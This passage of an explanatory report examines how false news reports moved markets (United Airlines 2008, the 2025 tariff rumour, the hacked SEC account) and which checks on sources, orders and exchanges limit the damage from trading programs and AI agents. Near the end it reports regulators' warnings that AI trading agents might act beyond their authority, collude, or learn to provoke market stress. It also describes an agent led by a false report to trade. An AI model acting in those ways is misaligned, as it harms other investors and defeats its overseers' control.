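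Roberts has a similar worry about Robinhood and asks what would happen if its customers' agents bought or sold the same asset together. In the earlier price-impact example, $1 billion of selling lowers an index fund's price by 1%. For the 150,000 accounts open in September to sell that much at once, each would have to sell about $6,700. A false report led Wang and Saxena's agent to trade more than twice that amount, but their agent had $20,000 to spend, and many customers may give theirs much less. Customers who kept the approval setting on would also respond at different times, and some would check the news first.

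## How far other false reports moved prices, and for how long

Unlike the replays of past prices, other false reports show how far prices can move. Some moved prices much further than the Associated Press tweet did, and in one case the effect outlasted the correction by about a week. The brief fall after the tweet, taken alone, would suggest too little harm.

### United Airlines, 8 September 2008

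The best-studied case began with a true story that was almost six years old, a December 2002 Chicago Tribune report that the parent company of United Airlines had filed for bankruptcy. The company emerged from bankruptcy in 2006, but the article stayed in an online archive that the Tribune shared with the Sun-Sentinel, a Florida newspaper.

*Sell the rumour, buy the fact?* (Marshall, Visaltanachoti and Cooper, 2012) traces how the old article became news again. At about 1 a.m. on Sunday 7 September 2008, someone opened it on the Sun-Sentinel's website. Few people were using the site then, so that one visit was probably enough to put the article on the list of most-viewed business stories. Google's software found it there about 37 minutes later. The page had no standard dateline, so the software treated the article as new and added it to Google News.

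On Monday morning an employee of Income Securities Advisor, a financial information firm, found the article while searching for recent bankruptcies and sent a summary to Bloomberg's terminal service. Schaper (2008) reported for NPR that the firm insisted Google had dated the story 8 September 2008. But the article gave United's share price as 97 cents, a clue that it was old, since the shares were trading at about $12.

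*The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*, a 2009 study by Carvalho, Klagge and Moench for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reconstructs what happened next.

| Time (Eastern) | Event | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| 10:53 | The summary reaches Bloomberg's service | $11.85 |
| 10:57 | The price starts to fall sharply | |
| 11:00 | The price reaches its low | $3.00 |
| 11:03 | A Bloomberg News headline cites the article | |
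| 11:07 | Nasdaq halts trading | About $8 |
| 11:16 | Bloomberg reports United's denial | |
| 12:30 | Trading resumes | About $11.25 |
| 16:00 | The market closes | $10.92 |

The low was 76% below Friday's close of $12.30. Marshall and colleagues report a slightly higher low of $3.25, 73% below Monday's opening price.

The price had recovered more than half of its fall before the halt, which came before Bloomberg reported the denial. Some traders evidently doubted the report or thought $3 was too cheap. The halt stopped further panic selling, but it also prevented people who had sold from buying back. If a stop-loss order sold 1,000 shares at $5 on the way down and the owner didn't notice before 11:07, the owner could next buy them back at about $11.25, for $6,250 more than the sale had brought in.

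Market makers pulled back, as they did in 2013. At 11:00 the spread was 4.62% of the share price, 55 times as wide as ten minutes earlier. Marshall and colleagues conclude that market makers feared trading with better-informed people.

It isn't clear how much of the selling came from programs. The employee who wrote the summary was part of the chain between the Sun-Sentinel and Bloomberg, although a Los Angeles Times editorial, *United it fell*, argued that a human anywhere in that chain would have prevented the episode. In Carvalho and colleagues' timeline, the price began to fall four minutes after the summary arrived, which is very slow for a news-reading algorithm and long enough for a person to read it and sell. Marshall and colleagues put the start of the decline closer to 10:53, so the gap may have been shorter.

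Once the fall began, the share lost three-quarters of its value in about three minutes. A commentator in a press report reposted by Catholic Online blamed sell orders that computers trigger when a price moves. Lei and Li (2012), in *Short‐lived information and order strategies*, found that traders used intermarket sweep orders, which can trade on several exchanges at once and put speed ahead of the best price. They suggest these orders could magnify the effect of false information. Either a person or a program can send one, so the finding doesn't show which was selling.

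A novelty score like RavenPack's would not have caught the mistake, because nobody had reported a United bankruptcy for years.

### A week below the expected price

By the afternoon of 8 September, anyone following the news could have known that the bankruptcy report was false. The shares still closed that day 11.2% below Friday's price, and they traded as low as $9.12 on 11 September.

To find out how much of this was due to the false report, Carvalho and colleagues needed to know what the price would have been without it. They estimated how United's shares normally moved with the rest of the market:

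r_U − r_f = c + β_M(r_M − r_f) + β_A(r_A − r_f) + β_O(r_O − r_f) + e

r_U is the return on United's shares over 15 minutes, and r_f is the return on a safe loan. r_M, r_A and r_O are the returns on the S&P 500, an index of airlines worldwide and crude oil. Each β measures how strongly United's shares responded to one of these three, c is a constant, and e is what the other terms don't explain. The estimate of β_M was 1.9, so the model predicted that United's shares would rise about 1.9% if the S&P 500 rose 1% while airlines and oil stayed the same.

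The researchers estimated the equation on data from March to 5 September. They then used it, with the actual movements of the market, airlines and oil after that date, to predict United's price.

The model explained only 40% of the variation in United's returns, so its predictions had a wide margin of error. The standard error was about 1.3% for a single 15-minute interval, and it grows with the square root of the number of intervals. A trading day has 26 intervals, so after three days the standard error was 1.3% × √78, or about 11%, and two standard errors were 23%. United's shares stayed more than two standard errors below the predicted price until the end of 10 September.

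The shares came back within one standard error of the predicted price on 15 September and reached the predicted price the next day. The return to within one standard error is weak evidence of a recovery, because the margin of error kept widening. The size of the gap between the actual and predicted prices is better evidence. It averaged 19% from 9 to 12 September and reached 25% at its widest, but it was only 1.6% on 16 September and averaged 0.3% from then until 24 September.

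This delay also harmed people who had never seen the report. Someone who sold United shares on 10 September to pay a bill got roughly a fifth less than the price the model estimated.

Carvalho and colleagues tested three explanations for the slow recovery:

- Liquidity might have stayed low, so that buyers demanded a discount. But the spread at the close was only six cents on 8 September and never more than three cents on the following days, which was close to normal.
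- Investors might have lost confidence in news about United and assumed the worst. That should have made the price more volatile and sharp falls more common, but neither happened on the days after the report.
- United depended on JPMorgan Chase for cash, and the bank was demanding more collateral from Lehman Brothers, which went bankrupt on 15 September. Investors might have feared that United would be next. But adding bank shares to the model barely changed its predictions.

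Marshall and colleagues were also puzzled, since nothing prevented investors from buying the shares at the lower price. Over the next five days, trading in United was about 15% lower than before the report, while trading in related companies increased. They infer that most investors didn't think the shares were cheap.

A psychological experiment offers another possible explanation, but the effect it found on individual beliefs is much too small to explain a 19% gap in price, especially when other investors could profit by correcting it. According to The Evidence-Based Investor, a blog that covered the experiment in 2026, the researchers gave people false information and then told them with certainty that it was irrelevant. A false statistic still shifted their beliefs by about one percentage point, and a false story shifted them by 4.22 points. If investors react in the same way, a bankruptcy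 story could keep a share price down after everyone knows it is false.

The simplest explanation may be that something else was depressing United's shares. The model removes the effects of the market, airlines and oil, but it counts everything else, including any real bad news about United that week, as an effect of the false report. The week before Lehman's collapse was also an unusual time to test how quickly investors correct a mistake.

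### The airlines that the story didn't mention

The false report also drove down the shares of United's competitors. American, Continental, Delta and US Airways fell 25.6% to 31.8% at their lowest that morning and closed 2.5% to 5.3% down. At the worst moment, the five airlines together had lost about $3.5 billion in market value.

The two studies give different estimates of how long this lasted. Using the same kind of model as for United, Carvalho and colleagues found that the four competitors took about a week to recover fully. Marshall and colleagues found that other airlines were back above their opening prices by 12:54 p.m., about two hours after the fall began. But they used an average of 14 airlines, which fell by only 12%, and compared it with opening prices instead of predicted ones. The four airlines that fell furthest could have recovered more slowly than that average.

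### The tariff report of 7 April 2025

The false report that moved the most money was about US trade policy. President Trump announced tariffs on most countries on 2 April 2025, and the S&P 500 fell 10.5% over the next two trading days, according to a Reuters report carried by Fidelity. At about 8:30 the following Monday, a Fox News interviewer asked Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause in the tariffs. Hassett replied that the president would decide what the president would decide.

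Less than two hours later, this had become a headline that Trump was considering a pause for all countries except China. CNN's *How Actual ‘Fake News’ on X Caused Real Market Whiplash Monday Morning* (2025) traces how it spread. An account called Hammer Capital, with barely 1,000 followers, posted it on X (formerly Twitter) at 10:11. At about 10:12, traders were cheering on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange. A minute later, an account called Walter Bloomberg copied the post to more than 800,000 followers. The account has no connection to Bloomberg, but it often posts accurate headlines from major news services. By 10:15, CNBC was reading the headline on air while its anchors were still looking for the source, and by 10:19 Reuters had sent an alert citing CNBC.

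The S&P 500 gained $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18, according to NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs*. The Journal's *How one tweet sent the US stock market* puts the rise at nearly 6%, and Roberts (2025), in *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause*, puts it at more than 7%. An Associated Press story in the Arizona Daily Star reports a swing from a 4.7% loss to a 3.4% gain, a rise of 8.5% from the index's low. The larger figures probably include some of the recovery that, according to CNN, was already under way, so 6% is the best measure of the report's effect, though even that may be too high.

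Sources also differ on how long the White House took to deny the report. Roberts says an hour, while the Associated Press' *Bogus report on tariff pause briefly lifted markets* (2025) says 20 minutes. Prices fit the shorter time better, because the index had lost more than $2.2 trillion of its gain by 10:40. The index closed down 0.2%, according to Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025).

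There is good evidence, including the cheering on the trading floor, that people reacted to the report. Hammer Capital said it was only repeating a headline that trading desks had begun sending out at 10:09. If so, traders were passing the report to one another before it appeared on X. Programs that follow prices probably also bought, but none of these accounts shows how much of the buying they did. A program that read only Reuters would have received the news at 10:19, after most of the rise, and bought near the top.

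Waiting for a second source would not have helped much. By 10:19 a program could have found the report on X, CNBC and Reuters, but Reuters had relied on CNBC, and CNBC never said where its information came from.

Two days later, on 9 April, Trump did suspend many of the tariffs for 90 days, while raising those on China. *Understanding Sectoral Responses to Tariff Uncertainty via a High-Dimensional Mediation Analysis* (2026) reports that the average share in its sample rose by about 8.3% that day. If traders on 7 April expected a real pause to raise prices that much, and thought the report was about 72% likely to be true, a 6% rise would have been reasonable. The calculation is rough, since the report said only that Trump was considering a pause, and much had changed in two days. But it shows that a rise this large could have happened without programs amplifying it.

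### A fake image, a hacked regulator and test headlines

On 22 May 2023 a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter. Many of the accounts that shared it had blue check marks, which anyone could buy by then, according to NPR (2023). One of them impersonated Bloomberg News, and another belonged to the Russian state broadcaster RT. The S&P 500 fell about 0.3%. The Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023) called this possibly the first time an AI-generated image had moved the market.

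The dip lasted ten minutes, according to The Star's *Fake image of a Pentagon explosion briefly goes viral* (2023). The Donut (2023), a newsletter, reported that prices fell for half an hour and recovered minutes after the local fire department's denial at around 10:30. Anadolu Agency (2023) reported that the S&P 500 was back above its previous close by 10:11. Index movements of 0.3% are common, so some of the fall may have been unrelated to the image. Dogwood reported that the false claim circulated on investment websites popular with day traders, which suggests that people did some of the selling.

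The case most like the Associated Press hack was a false post on the X account of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Attackers took over the phone number linked to the account, used it to reset the password, and posted at 4:11 p.m. on 9 January 2024 that the SEC had approved the first funds that hold bitcoin directly. The SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, denied the report from a separate account at 4:26, and a correction appeared on the hacked account at 4:42, according to the SEC (2024).

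Bitcoin rose from about $46,730 to just under $48,000, or 2.7%, then fell to around $45,200 after the denial, according to SecurityWeek. That was 3.3% below where it had started, possibly because the denial made some traders less confident that approval was coming. The commission approved the funds the next day. None of these accounts shows whether programs or people did the trading.

The people who hacked the SEC's X account wanted to move a price, unlike the group that hacked the Associated Press. Eric Council Jr. used a fake identity card to get control of the account's phone number. He received about $50,000 for this kind of work and was sentenced to 14 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Alabama Man Sentenced in Hack of SEC X Account*.

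The best evidence of trading programs reacting on their own comes from test headlines that Dow Jones Newswires published by accident between 9:34 and 9:36 a.m. on 10 October 2017. The headlines said that Google was buying Apple for $9 billion, a small fraction of Apple's value. One said that Steve Jobs, who had died in 2011, had suggested the deal in his will. Neowin reported that Apple's shares rose 1.3%, to $158, and returned to $156 after Dow Jones disowned the headlines.

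No informed person would have believed this, so Gizmodo (2017) thought trading algorithms had probably caused the blip. This is plausible because takeover news usually raises the price of the company being bought, and RavenPack's software read the Dow Jones newswires. But nobody has published trading records to confirm it, and prices often jump around in the first minutes after the market opens. City AM's *Dow Jones newswire reports false story on Google buying Apple* described Apple's shares as "mostly unmoved".

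### What affects the size and duration

Carvalho and colleagues mention two earlier hoaxes. In April 1999 a fake Bloomberg web page announced a takeover of PairGain Technologies, and in August 2000 a forged press release said that Emulex, another technology company, was restating its earnings.

| False report | Apparent source | Largest move | Time to denial | Effect after the denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
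| PairGain, 1999 | Imitation Bloomberg page | Over +30% | Same day | Closed up 10.3% |
| Emulex, 2000 | Press release carried by Bloomberg | Over −58% | Same day | Closed down 6.5% |
| United, 2008 | Bloomberg's terminal service | −76% | About 20 minutes | Closed down 11.2%, recovered in about a week |
| Apple, 2017 | Dow Jones Newswires | +1.3% | Minutes | None visible |
| Pentagon, 2023 | Accounts with blue check marks, RT | −0.3% | Up to 30 minutes | None visible |
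| SEC, 2024 | The regulator's own account | +2.7% | 15 minutes | Fell to 3.3% below the starting price |
| Tariffs, 2025 | X, then CNBC and Reuters | About +6% | About 20 minutes | Over 90% of the gain gone by 10:40 |

As in the tariff calculation, the size of a move depends on how likely traders think the report is to be true and how far the price would move if it were. Traders judge that likelihood by how much they trust the source and how plausible the claim is. Dow Jones was a trusted source, but the claim about Apple was absurd, so the shares hardly moved. The Pentagon report was more plausible but came from weaker sources. The content of the news determines how far the price would move if the report were true. A bankruptcy can make shares almost worthless. The bitcoin report came from the regulator's own account but had a smaller effect, probably because many traders already expected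 approval.

The speed of a denial does not seem to determine how long prices take to recover. United's denial reached Bloomberg about 20 minutes after the shares began to fall, and the White House took about as long to deny the tariff report. Yet most of the effect on the S&P 500 had gone by 10:40, while United's shares took a week to recover. Faster denials would still have reduced the number of people who traded at the wrong price.

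The distinction between reports about one company and reports about the whole market fits the pattern better. At PairGain, Emulex and United, part of the price effect remained at the close, even though investors knew by then that the reports were false. The Pentagon and tariff reports had no obvious lasting effect on the S&P 500. Apple is an exception among the single-company reports, but it was far larger than United, which was worth about $1.6 billion.

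A lasting effect on the whole market is also harder to detect than one on a single stock. Carvalho and colleagues could compare United with the S&P 500, other airlines and oil, but the S&P 500 has no similar benchmark. On 7 April 2025, Trump threatened higher tariffs on China soon after the denial, which would have hidden any small remaining effect.

### Why the famous cases mislead

These cases are a selected sample, because journalists and researchers write about false reports that visibly move prices. If 1,000 false reports appeared in a year and only ten noticeably moved a price, someone who studied those ten would conclude that false reports always move prices, even though the other 990 had no noticeable effect.

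*Fake News*, a broader study of false articles about companies, found effects mainly at small companies with many individual shareholders. The effects were stronger when the articles circulated more widely. An earlier version of the study reported no such pattern at large companies. Most false reports about large companies may therefore have little effect, and the effects in the famous cases may be larger than is typical.

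The selection could have the opposite effect on duration. A false report is easy to recognise when the price jumps suddenly, then reverses quickly after a denial. If nobody exposes the report, the price movement looks like a response to ordinary news and could last for months without appearing in any list of false reports.

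## Checks on the source, the decision and the order

The three views of the 2013 crash lead to different remedies. People who trust the rule that programs can only place orders will want to tighten it with caps on order size and price. Those who worry that programs take in information from too many sources will want them to check those sources, and those who blame the market will want the exchanges to act. A firm can combine several of these checks, but all have drawbacks, and some protect the firm at the expense of other traders.

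### Checking the source

Some trading firms avoided the 2013 fall completely. According to Rogow, their programs compared the tweet with dozens of other variables, including broad market movements, posts from other verified sources, the locations of tweets and whether tweets were clustering around the event. When none of these confirmed the report, automatic kill switches stopped the programs from trading. These firms' experience is the best real-world evidence that a wider range of inputs can make a program safer.

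Rogow doesn't name the firms or say how many there were, so readers can't tell from the account how common such checks were. The one expert quoted on the subject was Oli Freeling-Wilkinson of Knowsis, a London analytics firm that sold funds an alternative to raw tweets. Freeling-Wilkinson said that traders "can't treat [Twitter] like a news source".

Broad market movements are a poor way to confirm a report. A program that checked prices a minute after the tweet would have found a falling market and might have treated the fall as proof of an attack.

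Location is more informative for a public event. A real explosion at the White House would soon have led people nearby to post about it in their own words, whereas the false tweet mostly produced retweets. But bystanders can't confirm a bankruptcy or a regulator's decision. A hoaxer can now also invent bystanders' posts, since fabricated text costs almost nothing to produce, as Wang and Saxena point out. Tests of writing style have a similar weakness, because a careful forger can copy a news agency's style.

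A digital signature is harder to copy. The publisher uses a secret key to attach a code to each message, and the reader's software checks that the code matches both the publisher and the text. The hackers had the Associated Press's Twitter password, but they would also have needed its signing key to forge a signed message. However, a signature proves only who sent a message, not that the message is true.

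The table shows how three source checks would probably have handled some of the false reports from the previous section.

| False report | Second independent source | Publisher's signature | Posts by people nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press, 2013 | Stops it | Stops it, unless the key is stolen too | Stops it |
| United, 2008 | Stops it | Passes, but a signed date would reveal its age | Not applicable |
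| Apple, 2017 | Stops it | Passes, because Dow Jones really sent it | Not applicable |
| Pentagon, 2023 | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it, unless the posts are fake |
| Tariffs, 2025 | Stops it only if the program knows that Reuters relied on CNBC | Passes once Reuters sends its alert | Not applicable |

Waiting for a second source works best, provided the program can recognise copies of the first report. Wang and Saxena think corroboration from independent feeds would be a stronger defence than having several agents review one feed, but they didn't test this. Corroboration also seems rare in research. In their earlier review of 15 academic designs for trading systems, they found none that both verified where a news item came from and compared it with other outlets.

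### The cost of a 30-second wait

Waiting for confirmation costs a firm money when the news is true. The earlier program, which holds $200,000 of an index fund, saves $1,000 by selling immediately if a report of an attack is true, and loses $1,900 if it is false.

Suppose that the saving halves every five seconds as other traders react, a rate invented to illustrate an advantage that fades quickly. After 30 seconds the saving has halved six times, to about $16. Suppose also that a second source always confirms a true report within 30 seconds and never confirms a false one, which is the best possible case for waiting.

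| | Sell everything at once | Sell a quarter at once and the rest if confirmed | Sell only if confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True report | +$1,000 | +$262 | +$16 |
| False report | −$1,900 | −$475 | $0 |
| Average if 99% of reports are true | +$971 | +$254 | +$15 |
| Average if 50% of reports are true | −$450 | −$107 | +$8 |

As before, selling at once is best on average if more than about 66% of reports are true. If 99% are true, waiting is better only if a mistaken sale costs more than about $97,000, or nearly half the holding. A firm that counts only its own losses therefore has little reason to wait when its source is reliable. Its mistaken sale may also cost other investors money, but the firm doesn't pay for that.

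Waiting for confirmation makes more sense for slower programs. If a retail customer's agent takes 20 seconds to decide, the saving on a true report has dropped to about $63. Selling without confirmation then beats waiting another ten seconds only if more than about 97.6% of reports are true.

What the program does if it finds no further news also matters. In 2013, a program that waited 30 seconds and then sold unless it found a denial would have sold during the fall, while a program that required confirmation would have kept its shares. Longer waits aren't always safer, because a false report can spread in the meantime, as the tariff report did from X to CNBC and Reuters within eight minutes.

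### Checking the decision

A firm can also make smaller trades on reports it trusts less. Emmett Kilduff of Eagle Intel told Carrier Management that his company would have forwarded the Associated Press tweet but marked it as a rumour. A trading program could respond to that label by selling a quarter of its holding, as in the middle column of the table above.

The smaller sale never has the best average result in that example, but it limits the damage from a single mistake. It also helps other traders. If 5,000 programs each sold $50,000 of the fund instead of $200,000, their total sales would fall from $1 billion to $250 million. Under the square-root law, the price would then drop by 0.5% instead of 1%.

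A firm can also treat an unconfirmed report as a reason to stop trading. The Trade noted after the crash that a news feed can act as a circuit breaker for an algorithm. Stopping protects the firm from trading on a hoax, but stopping a market-making program also removes its offers to buy. The kill switches that Rogow describes could have deepened the fall this way.

A firm can also have separate reviewers approve each trade, as in the star arrangement that Wang and Saxena tested. A reviewer that is merely cautious blocks true reports as well as false ones, so Wang and Saxena want researchers to compare defences at the same false-alarm rate.

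Suppose the program with $200,000 receives 1,000 reports, of which ten are false. A reviewer that stops nine of the false reports saves the firm $17,100, but each true report it stops costs the firm $1,000. Even a reviewer that causes no delay is therefore worth having only if it stops at most 17 of the 990 true reports.

A person can sometimes find better evidence than any of the agents, as a trader did in 2013 by phoning a client near the White House. But a phone call takes far too long for fast trading. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, considers it unrealistic to rely on a person to check everything AI agents do.

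### Limiting the order: Knight Capital

Position caps, price limits and automatic shut-offs work whether the mistake comes from a hoax, a misreading or a programming error. They take very little time and don't require anyone to know whether the news is true. But the program can still make the wrong trade, up to the limit.

Without effective limits, the order-sending software of the American broker Knight Capital lost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The software only sent orders, and false news played no part. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how the loss happened. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

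The software split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step elsewhere in the code and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When customers' orders arrived with the setting switched on, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it no longer counted the completed trades.

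While processing 212 customer orders, the faulty server made more than four million trades in 154 stocks. This left Knight with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and about $3.15 billion of short positions.

Knight did have limits, but they failed to stop the orders:

- The account that collected the unwanted shares had a position limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected this limit to the software that sent orders.
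- A price limit kept orders within 9.5% of the best price in the market, but it didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as these had. Even a working price limit would not have restricted the number of trades.
- Knight's main risk monitor displayed positions after the trades had happened. It sent no automatic alerts and didn't show the limits, so a person had to notice the problem and know which limit applied.

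Another system had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them, the SEC (2013) said when it announced the settlement.

An automatic position cap would have greatly reduced Knight's losses. Its unwanted positions totalled $6.65 billion. If they grew at a steady rate, they increased by about $2.5 million a second, so the $2 million limit would have stopped the software in less than a second. If losses had been proportional to the positions, Knight would have lost about $140,000.

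The case is strong evidence that limiting a program to orders isn't enough to protect its owner. The loss made it hard for Knight to meet its capital requirements, and its parent company merged with another trading firm, GETCO, the following July. The case also shows that orders can harm others. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades during the 45 minutes and the price moved by more than 10%. As a result, some other traders got worse prices and some got better ones.

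### Halting the market

Exchanges can stop trading even when each firm is within its own limits. US exchanges have market-wide halts, which apply when an index falls far enough in a day, and separate limits for single stocks. Both sets of rules were changing when the false tweet appeared. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* describes the old and new systems, and a notice from the exchange operator Direct Edge gives the dates when each stock moved to the new one.

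| | Before 8 April 2013 | On 23 April 2013 | Today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halts | Dow down 10%, 20% or 30% | S&P 500 down 7%, 13% or 20% | Same as on 23 April 2013 |
| Single stocks | Five-minute pause after a sharp move | Price bands for about 660 of some 1,460 large stocks and funds, older pauses for others | Price bands for nearly all listed shares and funds |

A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops all trading for 15 minutes if it happens before 3:25 p.m., and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The index was already up about 1% that day, so it would have had to fall about 7.9% from its level before the tweet to cause a halt, roughly eight times as far as it did.

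With a much lower threshold, such as 1%, normal daily price moves would have halted trading on many days in 2013.

Price bands are narrower. If a stock has averaged $100 over the past five minutes and has a 5% band, nobody can trade it below $95 or above $105. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. The bands range from 5% for some stocks to 75% for some very cheap ones. The largest S&P 500 fund had probably come under the new system the day before the tweet, but its fall of about 1% was far too small to reach even a 5% band.

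Bands would have mattered more for United in 2008. A 10% band around its price of $11.85 would at first have prevented anyone from selling the shares for less than about $10.67. But a five-minute pause starting just before 11:00 would have ended more than ten minutes before Bloomberg reported the denial, and the selling could have resumed.

Halts also don't cover every market or price movement. According to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a page on the SEC's website for investors, the single-stock bands apply only between 9:30 a.m. and 4 p.m. The false post about bitcoin funds in 2024 appeared at 4:11 p.m. and moved the price of bitcoin, which isn't a listed share. Market-wide halts apply only to falls, so they could not have stopped the jump after the false tariff report.

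### Rules for firms that send orders

The main US rule on trading programs is the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. It applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange, whether they trade for themselves or let customers trade through them. A broker must have controls designed to block erroneous orders and orders that would put a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit. It must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they meet the rule.

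Knight was the first firm the SEC punished under this rule, with a $12 million penalty. The rule had been in force for a year when Knight's software failed, so it did not ensure that the limits worked. *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* lists the rule among the obligations that the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, was emphasising that year.

The European Union's main law on the subject is the MiFID II directive, which has applied since January 2018. It requires firms that trade by algorithm to test their systems, set trading limits and notify their regulators. Detailed rules under the directive require limits on the price, value and number of orders, and a kill function that can cancel all of a firm's outstanding orders. Exchanges must also be able to halt trading after a large price movement.

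These rules mostly concern the order, not the report that prompted it. A firm that sold $200,000 of an index fund because of a hoax would probably not have broken any of them if it stayed within its limits. Neither set of limits caps the total that thousands of separate firms may sell at the same moment.

### What regulators have said about AI traders

In April 2025 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned that firms using the same AI models or data could take similar positions and make a forced sell-off worse. It also said that a trading model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. Such a model would need only the ability to place orders. The Bank noted that rules against market manipulation already applied, and that AI might also make markets more resilient by helping firms manage risk.

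The Bank's concern has grown since then. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee (FPC), told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). The following spring, the FPC asked for more work on AI agents in payments and markets (Bank of England, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). By November 2026 Hall was warning that AI trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

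Use of autonomous AI is still limited. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports an October survey of UK financial firms in which 46% had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover all kinds of financial work. Breeden said in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research.

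US regulators have so far relied on existing rules. In January 2026 FINRA warned that AI agents might act beyond their intended scope and authority, according to Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026). Mondaq's *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks and Use Cases for Agentic AI* adds that firms remain responsible for supervising their AI and face no new requirements specific to the technology. In June, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC how it viewed agent trading at retail brokers and raised the question of AI developers' accountability, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*.

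The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) reports that in November the committee called for strong access controls, monitoring and rigorous testing of AI models. These measures can keep an agent within its permitted actions, but Business Quarter reports that the committee was also concerned about agents that work as intended and respond to the same information. The Bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, are using simulated markets to find out which features of AI agents cause them to trade alike.

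Breeden suggested the research could also examine circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. A switch that stopped only AI traders would require exchanges to know which orders came from them. It could also remove a large share of buy orders just when other traders wanted to sell.
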